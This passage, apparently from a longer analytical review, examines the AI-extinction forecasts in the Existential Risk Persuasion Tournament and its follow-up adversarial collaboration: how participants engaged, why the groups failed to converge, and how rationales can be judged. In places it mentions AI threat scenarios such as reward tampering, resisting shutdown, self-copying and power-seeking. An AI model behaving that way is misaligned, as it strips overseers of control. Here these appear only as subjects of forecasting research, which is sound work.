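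Forecasters could have reached similar numbers without any chain, by anchoring on earlier estimates. Another commenter pointed out that the background material on AI risk listed seven such estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

The result also depends on how many steps the event is split into, which is partly a matter of taste. Someone who gives each step 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will get 33% from a chain of five steps and 11% from a chain of ten, even if both describe the same event. People may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. If developers have already released a misaligned AGI, they have probably been careless in other ways, so the chance that they fail to control it should be higher than it looks from today.

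A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. An AI system that misread a radar signal could contribute to a nuclear war without being an AGI or having any goals. Adding a separate 1% chance of this would raise the low forecaster's total for catastrophe from 2% to about 3%. It would hardly change the total for extinction if only one in 54 nuclear catastrophes causes extinction.

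A forecaster's most basic choice is whether to break extinction or survival into steps. Sceptics in the follow-up study argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct by 2100, while the concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right. If survival required five successes with a 90% chance each, the chance of disaster would be 41%, even though each step would probably succeed. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics had left this argument out of their summary of the other side's case.

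Another commenter there suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory because the historical record can't support them. Someone else agreed that this probably explained the concerned group's long arguments, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show whether survival is still the default once something more capable than humans exists. Both ways of multiplying assume an answer to that question.

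## How closely did the two groups engage with each other's arguments?

The experts and superforecasters engaged with each other less than you might expect from four months of debate and five million words. Engagement can mean taking part in the discussion, reading what the other side wrote, answering its arguments, or changing a forecast because of them. These don't always go together, since someone can read every comment closely and still reject them all, or change a forecast just by copying the team's median.

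In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked teams for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, and the organisers didn't require them to speak to one another.

### Taking part

The drop-out rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, but these rates are hard to reconcile with the tournament's other counts. If 19% of the 89 superforecasters had left, 72 would have remained, yet 78 answered the postmortem survey and the final median for extinction caused by AI includes forecasts from 88. The institute may have counted drop-outs from a larger group of people who started, in which case most of the 169 participants stayed to the end. Or it may have kept the last forecasts of people who left, in which case some of the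 final numbers come from people who never debated with the other group.

Even the participants who stayed could not exchange arguments with the other group until the tournament had been going for months, according to one who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. This participant also recalled that the organisers required activity on the forum when the teams first formed, but had stopped doing so by the time the two groups met. If this is right, people had to talk to their own group but not to the other. Another participant said they engaged less than they had wanted to because the tournament took so much effort and their motivation kept falling.

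In comments on Astral Codex Ten's post about the results, several people described thin participation in the tournament. One participant, magic9mushroom, said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and compared its level to that of ordinary people on the internet. The 169 participants ended up in nine teams of about 19, so a third would be around six people. Dogiv saw "a lot of low effort participation", and another participant, Sergio, reported the same. The two were probably on different teams, because Sergio didn't recognise Dogiv's unusually high forecast of 22% for AI-caused extinction.

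But sclmlw, who also took part, thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. All of these accounts could be accurate. If the least interested people stopped commenting first, the later discussions would have had fewer participants and better arguments.

These recollections come from a handful of people who chose to comment, and disappointed participants may have been more likely to do so. Dogiv's forecast was also seven times the AI experts' median, so he had persuaded almost no one. The complaints are good evidence that some teams had weak discussions, but we can't tell from them how many did.

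### Reading the other side

Finding out what people read is harder, but the amount of text limits how much they could have read. If the five million words were spread evenly over nine teams, each team wrote about 555,000, which would take 37 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The organisers' minimum of three hours a week totalled 36 to 48 hours. Reading all of their own team's text could have taken someone who did only the minimum nearly all of that time, leaving little for research, forecasting or writing.

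The discussion of AI was more manageable. Its one million words come to about 110,000 per team, or seven and a half hours of reading. A participant who cared mostly about AI could have read everything their teammates wrote about it, but the tournament gave people many other things to do.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who later wrote about taking part, thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Someone with 48 hours could give a little over three hours to each of 15 questions, but only 49 minutes to each of 59. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, meaning disagreements that would change people's forecasts if settled. He suggested two: when an unaligned AGI would become dangerous, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman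 ability. To concentrate on these, the teams would have had to ignore most of the questions during the persuasion stages.

McCluskey also found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He tried to explain the case for rapid progress, but felt he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Someone who had looked closely and still thought it was hype might have seemed just as inattentive to him.

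The reciprocal scores don't settle this, because superforecasters could have learned the experts' numbers without reading any of their reasons.

### Answering arguments

Participants had some financial reason to write things their teammates would find useful. The institute didn't explain in its announcement how it judged persuasiveness, but Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and that the organisers paid cash prizes to people who did well.

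Votes from teammates could encourage people to answer objections, since an AI expert on a team of sceptics would need to write something the sceptics valued. They could also reward people for stating the team's existing opinion well. When teams contained only experts or only superforecasters, every voter came from the writer's own group, so a good answer to the other group might have earned no votes because no teammate was asking for one.

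Karger read the discussions as they happened and saw both useful and useless exchanges. In one type of useless exchange, an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two would argue without making progress. The superforecaster had answered the argument as the expert gave it. A more useful exchange would have required the expert to explain how Ord reached his numbers and the superforecaster to respond to that reasoning.

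Karger, speaking from memory, said that in the more productive exchanges one participant pointed out a fact that another had forgotten, and the second agreed to update. Reminding someone of a fact is much easier than resolving a disagreement about how much to trust an author. Karger didn't say which group the people in his examples of successful persuasion came from.

McCluskey's one clear success also began with something specific. Another participant thought that how an AI could understand causes was a great mystery. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for working out what causes what, and the participant could then imagine somebody solving the problem. McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts he never got around to describing.

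This is probably the best documented case of a participant identifying a doubt, answering it and getting a response. However, the exchange fell well short of agreement about AI, and it may not have been between members of different groups, because McCluskey was a superforecaster and the person he persuaded may have been one too.

The institute's post on AI risk includes excerpts from the team summaries, most of them only a sentence or two long. Some contain replies to opposing arguments, but most of the opposing points appear side by side without a reply.

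Team 338 recorded one of the clearest replies. It answered the point that isolated groups would be hard to kill with nuclear or biological weapons with the "counter-argument" that AGI could develop new technologies. This directly rejects the assumption that an AI would be limited to known weapons. The excerpts don't include a response from the sceptics, who might have asked why anyone should expect such a technology to exist.

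The same team also described a scenario in which an AI alters the atmosphere, which would kill people in remote places too. This is a good and more specific answer to the objection about remote survivors, but in the published excerpts it appears as one way extinction could happen, not as a reply. It isn't clear that the forecasters who raised the objection ever connected the two.

Team 343 did more to test particular claims. After naming tiny machines and specially designed proteins as possible weapons, it asked how an AGI would get the proteins made even if it could design them, whether they could do anything that existing proteins can't, and how anyone would manufacture and spread enough of them to kill a tenth of humanity. A biologist could answer each question separately, and one answer might change a forecast even if the other questions remained open. The team raised similar doubts about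 new pathogens. It engaged closely with the other side's case, although the excerpts show no attempt to resolve the doubts.

Team 341's summary gives more of the case for worry, including its AI expert's argument that an advanced system would tamper with its own reward and then stop people from interfering. Members with lower forecasts expected that nobody would give AI sole control of nuclear weapons, and that people would recognise the dangers in time. Their point about weapons didn't address what an AI might do to protect its reward, because the expert's argument didn't require anyone to give it weapons. Each side could therefore accept most of what the other had written without changing its forecast.

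Other teams argued about whom to believe, much as in Karger's example about Ord. Team 342 reported that two participants thought forecasters shouldn't give much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, because he was extremely confident and had made wrong predictions. The team also said the field lacked "real experts". Team 340 wanted forecasters to be cautious about predictions from AI experts and enthusiasts because these groups had been too optimistic about progress. These objections answer appeals to authority without addressing any argument the authorities had made.

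Some of this separation comes from how the teams wrote the summaries and how the institute published them. The organisers didn't ask teams to record how each side had replied to the other. The institute then sorted the arguments for and against under each heading in its post, which could easily have split a reply from the point it answered. A long and careful exchange in a comment thread might appear only as two opposing sentences.

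One person who understood both sides could have written both team 338's objection and the counter-argument to it, even if no two members had discussed them. The excerpts are therefore better evidence that some participants knew the objections than that the two groups debated them.

### Changing forecasts

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's working paper, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs". The medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 moved more than this might suggest. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger compared the forecasts that people gave privately in the first stage with those at the end:

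| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap fell by about half in percentage points, but only by a third as a ratio. Karger rounded both ratios to about ten and concluded that there wasn't much convergence in ratio terms. He also mentioned some convergence on AI-caused extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk.

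Both medians fell, so the experts moved towards the superforecasters, while the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original position. If the superforecasters had stayed at 0.5%, the experts' final median would have been six times theirs instead of eight. Some superforecasters may have raised their forecasts after talking to experts, but the group's median did not rise.

The experts' forecasts may have fallen for reasons other than persuasion by the superforecasters. Karger suggested that news at the time, when people were paying more attention to AI safety, may have made experts less worried. That could also help explain why both groups' forecasts fell. These figures cover only the start and the end, so some of the experts' fall could have happened while they were still talking only to other experts.

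Drop-out could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five experts start with forecasts of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 6%. If the two with the highest forecasts leave, the median falls to 3%. The comparison is a reliable test of persuasion only if the same people gave both sets of answers.

Karger acknowledged that uneven drop-out was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He was less worried about the final medians, partly because he thought the people who left wouldn't have updated much. Even if he was right, their leaving could still have shifted the medians, depending on how high their forecasts were.

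The p-value for the convergence was below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change this large if every forecast were independent. Karger warned against relying on the p-value. Members of a team read the same comments and could see one another's forecasts, so a single persuasive comment might move several people. Nine teams therefore provide much less independent evidence than 169 people working separately would.

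The pattern was different on a question about AI computing in 2030. Experts started much higher than superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. This looks more like two groups learning from each other, but Karger says the organisers had too little data to measure convergence on the 45 shorter-run questions, which included this one. Participants answered only some of those questions at the start and added others later, so the early and late medians could come from different people.

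Opinions within each group didn't consistently converge with discussion either. Hadshar found that the spread of dates for advanced AI grew among the AI experts. Only nine of them answered, so one or two people changing their dates could account for the increase.

Even a real change of forecast doesn't show that the forecaster had considered the other side's reasons. One participant recalled that some people deferred to the group average or to published estimates. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know, and wondered whether most of the changes were cases of "the blind leading the blind". A forecaster who moved from 6% to 3% because the team's median was lower would look the same in the data as one who had found a mistake in their own argument.

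### How the organisers responded

Karger agreed with much of the criticism. He said in the same interview that some conversations were "incredibly high quality" and that others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He found it very hard to estimate how common each kind was, but he saw high-quality engagement from every group and didn't think the poor discussions were a reason to trust one group over another. As an organiser, he had an interest in the tournament's reputation, but he had also seen far more of the discussion than any participant could have.

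He replied that critics can say the participants in any study should have spent longer or thought harder, and that the XPT had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than other studies of these risks. This is a fair defence of the tournament as a survey, since some of the earlier estimates he had found came from people at a conference who wrote down their forecasts very quickly. But it doesn't show whether the two groups understood each other, because a tournament can involve far more discussion than a questionnaire and still leave the main objections unanswered.

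Karger had come to roughly the same view of the workload as McCluskey. He thought the organisers should have asked fewer questions or had people concentrate on one topic, and expected that this would have improved the discussion. He also wished they had given the debate more structure. They hadn't assigned anyone to notice when two people were stuck and help them find the point on which they disagreed, or asked the pair to spend a couple of hours on a call working it out.

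During the tournament, at least one participant kept wanting to set up a chat server and arrange calls. They had often learned from conversations with people they disagreed with, but couldn't remember that ever happening in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. They recognised that calls would be harder to organise and would leave the researchers with less text to analyse.

For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute chose to survey 100 experts instead of bringing them together for months. Karger's reasons were that a survey would avoid drop-out, and that XPT participants had changed their forecasts so little that their initial answers were valuable by themselves. But a survey avoids drop-out by leaving out the debate. Using one in place of the tournament could also have given a different answer on AI, since the experts' initial median for extinction was 6%, twice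 the 3% that became the tournament's headline figure.

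## Why did neither group persuade the other?

The organisers had reason to expect the two groups to move closer together, because participants could read each other's evidence, argue about it for months and earn money for persuasive rationales. Karger wrote in the working paper that the tournament's most puzzling scientific question was why rational forecasters failed to converge under these conditions.

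The expectation that sharing evidence would bring the groups closer together rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A forecaster multiplies the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. Suppose an AI researcher and a superforecaster both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The researcher has evidence with a likelihood ratio of four and moves to 3.9%, while the superforecaster has evidence with a ratio of one half and moves to 0.5%. If they share their evidence, both end up at 2%.

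People who share evidence may still disagree if they start with different probabilities. Suppose one person starts at 3%, another starts at 0.38%, and both learn a fact with a likelihood ratio of three. They move to 8.5% and 1.1%. Both have responded correctly, but the first person's odds are still about eight times the second's. Sharing evidence guarantees agreement only among people who start with the same probability and interpret the evidence in the same way. XPT participants probably met neither condition.

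Participants could also have treated the other group's forecasts as evidence, but only if they trusted that group's judgment. Superforecasters could reasonably doubt that machine-learning researchers know how governments and armies would react to a dangerous AI, and AI experts could reasonably doubt that a good record of forecasting elections helps much in a technical field with few useful base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither group's record gave the other a clear reason to defer to it.

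### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 article that participants were not weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants may have searched for evidence that supported what they already believed, and that this became easier as the risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" fell. That risk is lower for a forecast about 2100 than for one about 2024, because the later forecast can't be checked for decades.

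If this is right, people with strong opinions should give extreme forecasts mainly for distant dates. Karger and colleagues found this pattern among the participants most worried about AI, who also overestimated other people's forecasts. But the same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only later.

Whether a forecast counts as extreme also depends on whether we compare forecasts by ratio or by percentage points. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the ratio was largest for the nearest date. The gap in percentage points was largest for the most distant date, rising from 0.02 for 2030 to 1.07 for 2050 and 2.62 for 2100. These figures cover all the AI experts, not just the most worried participants, so they don't contradict the article's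 finding.

A more serious weakness is that the article's abstract reports the test only for strong proponents of AI risk and mentions no equivalent for sceptics. Sceptics can look for confirmation too, for example by remembering 75 years of failed predictions about AI and paying less attention to recent predictions that were too cautious. An equivalent test would check whether the participants with the lowest forecasts for 2100 made more ordinary forecasts for nearer dates, and whether they underestimated other people's forecasts. It would need to compare forecasts using ratios, because a forecast can't be many percentage points below a median of 0.38%.

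Without that test, confirmatory search could at most explain why the worried participants kept their high forecasts, not why the superforecasters' median didn't rise. It would also be fairer to check whether the same people converged more on questions with early answers, but the organisers had too little data on those questions to measure this.

### Who volunteered

The two groups had very different backgrounds before their discussions began. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.

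The experts who had attended meetups might account for the expert group's high forecasts. In the most extreme case, every attendee gave a higher forecast than every other expert, and the median for all experts would equal the 86th percentile of the non-attendees' forecasts. Leaving out the attendees would then lower the median to the 50th percentile of those forecasts, which could be a large drop. If attendance was unrelated to forecasts, leaving out the attendees would change nothing. The organisers could find out which case is closer to the truth by comparing attendees with other experts in the same field.

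If selection helps explain the gap on AI, there should be a gap on other risks too, since the nuclear specialists had also volunteered for a tournament about existential risk. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. That ratio is almost as large as the ratio of eight for AI. An explanation that applies only to AI, such as a disagreement about when AGI will arrive, can't account for the nuclear gap.

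But the groups agreed closely about extinction from natural causes, so the selection would have to favour people who worry about dangers that humans create. The experts' greater pessimism about those dangers also might not be a bias. People may have started attending meetups because they already found the arguments convincing, and those who have studied a danger longest may understand it better.

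Selection explains why the groups disagreed at the start better than it explains why they still disagreed at the end. It may have contributed to the lasting disagreement because experts who had spent hundreds of hours on existential risk had probably already heard most of the sceptics' arguments. A reader of the results suggested that personality also played a part, though the organisers didn't test this. A forecasting tournament was a normal activity for superforecasters but a strange one for most experts, so the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

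### The numbers people saw first

The AI experts may have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has recently seen. Four of the seven earlier estimates listed in the background material were 5%, and the experts' first-stage median for extinction was 6%.

However, the superforecasters saw the same list and started at 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts more. Superforecasters may be better at resisting anchors, or they may have noticed that most of the estimates came from people connected to effective altruism and counted them as roughly one opinion. Anchoring could also have kept some forecasts down. A participant who gave a 22% chance of extinction suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates as the extreme "doomer" opinion and hadn't wanted to go above them.

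The experts' final median of 3% was further from 5%, in percentage points, than their initial median. If they had stayed anchored to 5% throughout the tournament, we would expect their final median to be closer to it.

The survey of the public gave stronger evidence that wording can change people's estimates, since the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so the examples may have caused some of the drop.

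Nobody has repeated this experiment with XPT participants. If asking for odds had reduced the experts' 3% by a factor of 80 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 10, both groups would have given about 0.04%. A difference in how the wording affected each group could therefore explain the whole gap. But if experts generally gave larger numbers, they should also have done so for extinction from natural causes, where the groups agreed. The wording makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it probably didn't cause the disagreement.

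### If AGI arrives

The groups may have disagreed about AI risk mainly because they expected AGI at different times. The organisers tested this in the postmortem survey by asking participants to forecast extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070, and again assuming that the economy had grown by more than 15% in a single year.

| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
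|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if growth passes 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if growth passes 15% by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row uses tournament forecasts from the people who answered the survey, so its figures differ from the headline medians of 0.38% and 3%.

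The groups' different AGI timelines explain part of the gap between their extinction forecasts, but most of it remains if AGI arrives. The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' then falls from about nine to six. The experts' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20% and the superforecasters' was 13%, a ratio of about 1.5. If AGI arrived, the experts thought extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these two ratios gives about nine, the ratio in the first row.

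The groups clearly disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI would be than about whether it would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 13% for AGI by 2070 and 1% for extinction by 2100 if that happened, which gives a 0.13% chance of both. Replacing only their AGI forecast with the experts' 20% raises the result to 0.2%, while replacing only their extinction forecast with the experts' 6% raises it to 0.78%. These results are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly.

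If both groups assume AGI, the gap between their forecasts grows from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Agreeing that AGI was coming would therefore have widened their disagreement, at least in percentage points.

When the organisers moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200 and kept the assumption of AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast tripled, while the experts' rose by only a sixth. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI might be dangerous, but not within its first few decades.

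Only 21 experts contributed to the first row and 23 to the others, compared with 78 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the same answer whether they assumed AGI or very fast growth, so the ratio falls from six to three only because the experts' median was 6% assuming AGI and 3% assuming fast growth. The median of 23 answers is the twelfth in order, so a few different answers could have moved it a long way. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that fast growth brings the groups closer than AGI does.

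Another problem is that the published survey question is about "the probability of human extinction", and doesn't limit this to extinction caused by AI or include the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. In the main tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all fields, the same figures as in the table's second row. This may be a coincidence, and the institute treats the answers as forecasts of AI risk. But if some participants included every cause, the assumption of AGI raised their forecasts of AI risk by less than the table suggests.

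### Trying again with more discussion

Astral Codex Ten's simpler explanation was that many participants hadn't encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing many other questions. The thin discussion in some teams makes this plausible. An obvious experiment would be to take fewer people, give them one topic and make sure they discuss it.

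Rosenberg and colleagues did this in their 2023 follow-up study, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. They called it an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. They chose sceptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had written good rationales. Most of the concerned participants hadn't taken part in the XPT. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between these groups doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

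The participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants a median of 31. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussions became hostile. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts.

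| Forecast of existential catastrophe caused by AI | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics barely moved as a group. Their median rose slightly and their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

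Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but mostly not because of the sceptics' arguments. Three said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three moved from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control, and one gave no reason.

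These changes also count against a simple version of the confirmatory-search explanation. Some of the most worried people noticed good news and substantially lowered their forecasts for 2100, even though nobody could ever hold them to account for those forecasts. They seem to have found events more persuasive than their opponents' arguments.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the study gave moderate evidence that a lack of engagement or understanding was not the main reason the groups failed to persuade each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched.

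The sceptics were much more likely than the other group to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern, meaning that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. This is a good reason to spend money on safety but not to raise a forecast, so someone who thinks the other side is mainly asking for caution can agree with them without changing their own forecast.

Listing an opponent's arguments is also an easy test of understanding, because someone can pass it without seeing why anyone finds those arguments convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Still, seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were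 dissatisfied.

The extra reading and question sessions were for the sceptics, so the study was a better test of whether they had missed the case for concern than of whether the concerned group had missed the case against it. The sceptics heard the arguments for about 80 hours, from people whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that superforecasters only needed to hear the arguments to be persuaded.

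### Searching for a crux before 2030

The groups might have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what they would then think about existential catastrophe.

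One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would become more worried if they saw a real demonstration, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group somewhat. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

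This result is small partly because of the arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that short-term expectations hardly matter. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 1% agree that METR has a 30% chance of making this finding. If it does, they would move to 27% and 2.4%, a gap of 24.6 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 17% and 0.4%, a gap of 16.6 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these gaps average 19 points, the same as the present gap.

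The same is true of other numbers, because each person's possible future forecasts must average out to their current one. If the answer could reverse which person's forecast is higher, the expected gap would be even larger than the current one. Two people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly notes that if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

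Low forecasts also limit how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%. And participants may interpret the same event differently. If someone reported that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically met the definition.

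The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term effects of AI on the economy, which people often argue about, did little to change either group's forecasts. This helps explain why a good argument could fail to persuade, since an alignment researcher could settle the question that mattered most to her and find that it hardly mattered to the sceptics. However, the researchers didn't ask how forecasts would change if several surprising events occurred together, which might close much more of the gap than any single event could.

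### Different expectations about the long run

Despite their different risk forecasts, both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Their median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future were four centuries apart. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require humans.

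This helps explain why the concerned group and the sceptics gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to the broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over that period, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100. But they gave only 0.12% to existential catastrophe by then, and 1% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, to take a milder form, or both.

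The thousand-year question changed both the list of outcomes and the deadline, so it can't show which change brought the groups closer. The postmortem survey changed only the deadline, and that alone lowered the ratio from six to 2.3. Both results suggest that many superforecasters took the danger seriously but thought it was further away.

Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups differed in outlook beyond AI, particularly on how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. This fits what participants wrote, but it may describe the disagreement more than explain it, because someone who has concluded that AI will be safe for centuries will also say that the world changes slowly. To show that the outlooks came first, researchers would need to find that the same people split the same way on subjects unrelated to AI. The institute lists this as a future project.

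The paper also proposes studying personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more fully, which could mean they were more conscientious. But nine of the eleven were superforecasters whom the researchers had chosen partly for their careful rationales, so they would probably have behaved this way whatever they thought about AI.

One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see a change of opinion among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though some may just want to agree with their friends. Either way, if most people wait for their peers to change their minds first, an argument from the other side can impress many of them without changing the group's median.

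## How good were the rationales?

Nobody can yet check the rationales about extinction by 2100 against the outcome, so they have to be judged by other standards. A forecaster's probabilities should be consistent across dates and related questions. A rationale should use a base rate where a suitable one exists, give evidence that readers can check, and describe the opposing case in a way its supporters would accept. Readers should also be able to follow how the reasons lead to the number. These standards can help identify bad reasoning, but a rationale that meets all of them can still be wrong, for example because its author chose the wrong base rate.

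### What accurate forecasters tend to write

Karvetski and colleagues (2021) used text-analysis software to study rationales from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, whose participants ranged from casual online workers to superforecasters. The best forecasters weighed conflicting considerations more, referred to more comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) and wrote more about the past.

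These features would be a poor way to grade the XPT rationales. Superforecasters are used to writing about base rates, so their rationales would probably score well whether or not their conclusions about AI were sound. Rewarding attention to the past would also penalise anyone who expects something unprecedented, such as human extinction, so the grades would favour low forecasts regardless of the merits of the arguments.

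The earlier tournaments also used a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose events that question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the official control group. But Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of such methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody has tested whether the methods can produce teams that cope with extreme risks.

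Their illustrative figures help show why rare events are harder. In this example, a superforecaster and an ordinary forecaster both raise the alarm before half of the events that happen, but the superforecaster also raises it for 16% of the events that don't happen, and the ordinary forecaster for 31%. If half of all possible events happen, the superforecaster's alarms are right 76% of the time and the ordinary forecaster's 62%. If only 0.38% happen, those shares fall to 1.2% and 0.6%. The superforecaster is still better, but it would take a very large number of events to show it.

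### Inconsistent answers

Consistency is the easiest standard to apply because it requires no opinion about AI. The probability that something happens by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Dogiv, a participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten's post, remembered people breaking this rule. He also remembered a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

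Some of these forecasters may have misunderstood the questions. Someone could have read "by 2050" as "between 2030 and 2050", and the forecaster who expected fewer than 100 future humans might have been answering in billions. Even so, these participants can't have checked their answers carefully. Dogiv hoped the organisers had filtered such answers out but didn't know, and it is still unclear whether they did.

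The published medians can't show how common the problem was. Suppose three people give an event chances of 1%, 2% and 9% of happening by 2030 and, in the same order, 5%, 6% and 3% by 2050. The median rises from 2% to 5%, as it should, even though the third person's forecasts contradict each other.

Using medians limits the effect of absurd answers, especially in large groups. Three absurdly high answers among 88 superforecasters would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking, but three among the five AI experts who forecast Bostrom's verdict on AGI would determine it. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found medians about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which suggests that many individual mistakes cancelled out.

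Forecasts on different questions should also fit together. In the postmortem survey, participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance of extinction if it arrived. These are related to their overall forecast by

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI).

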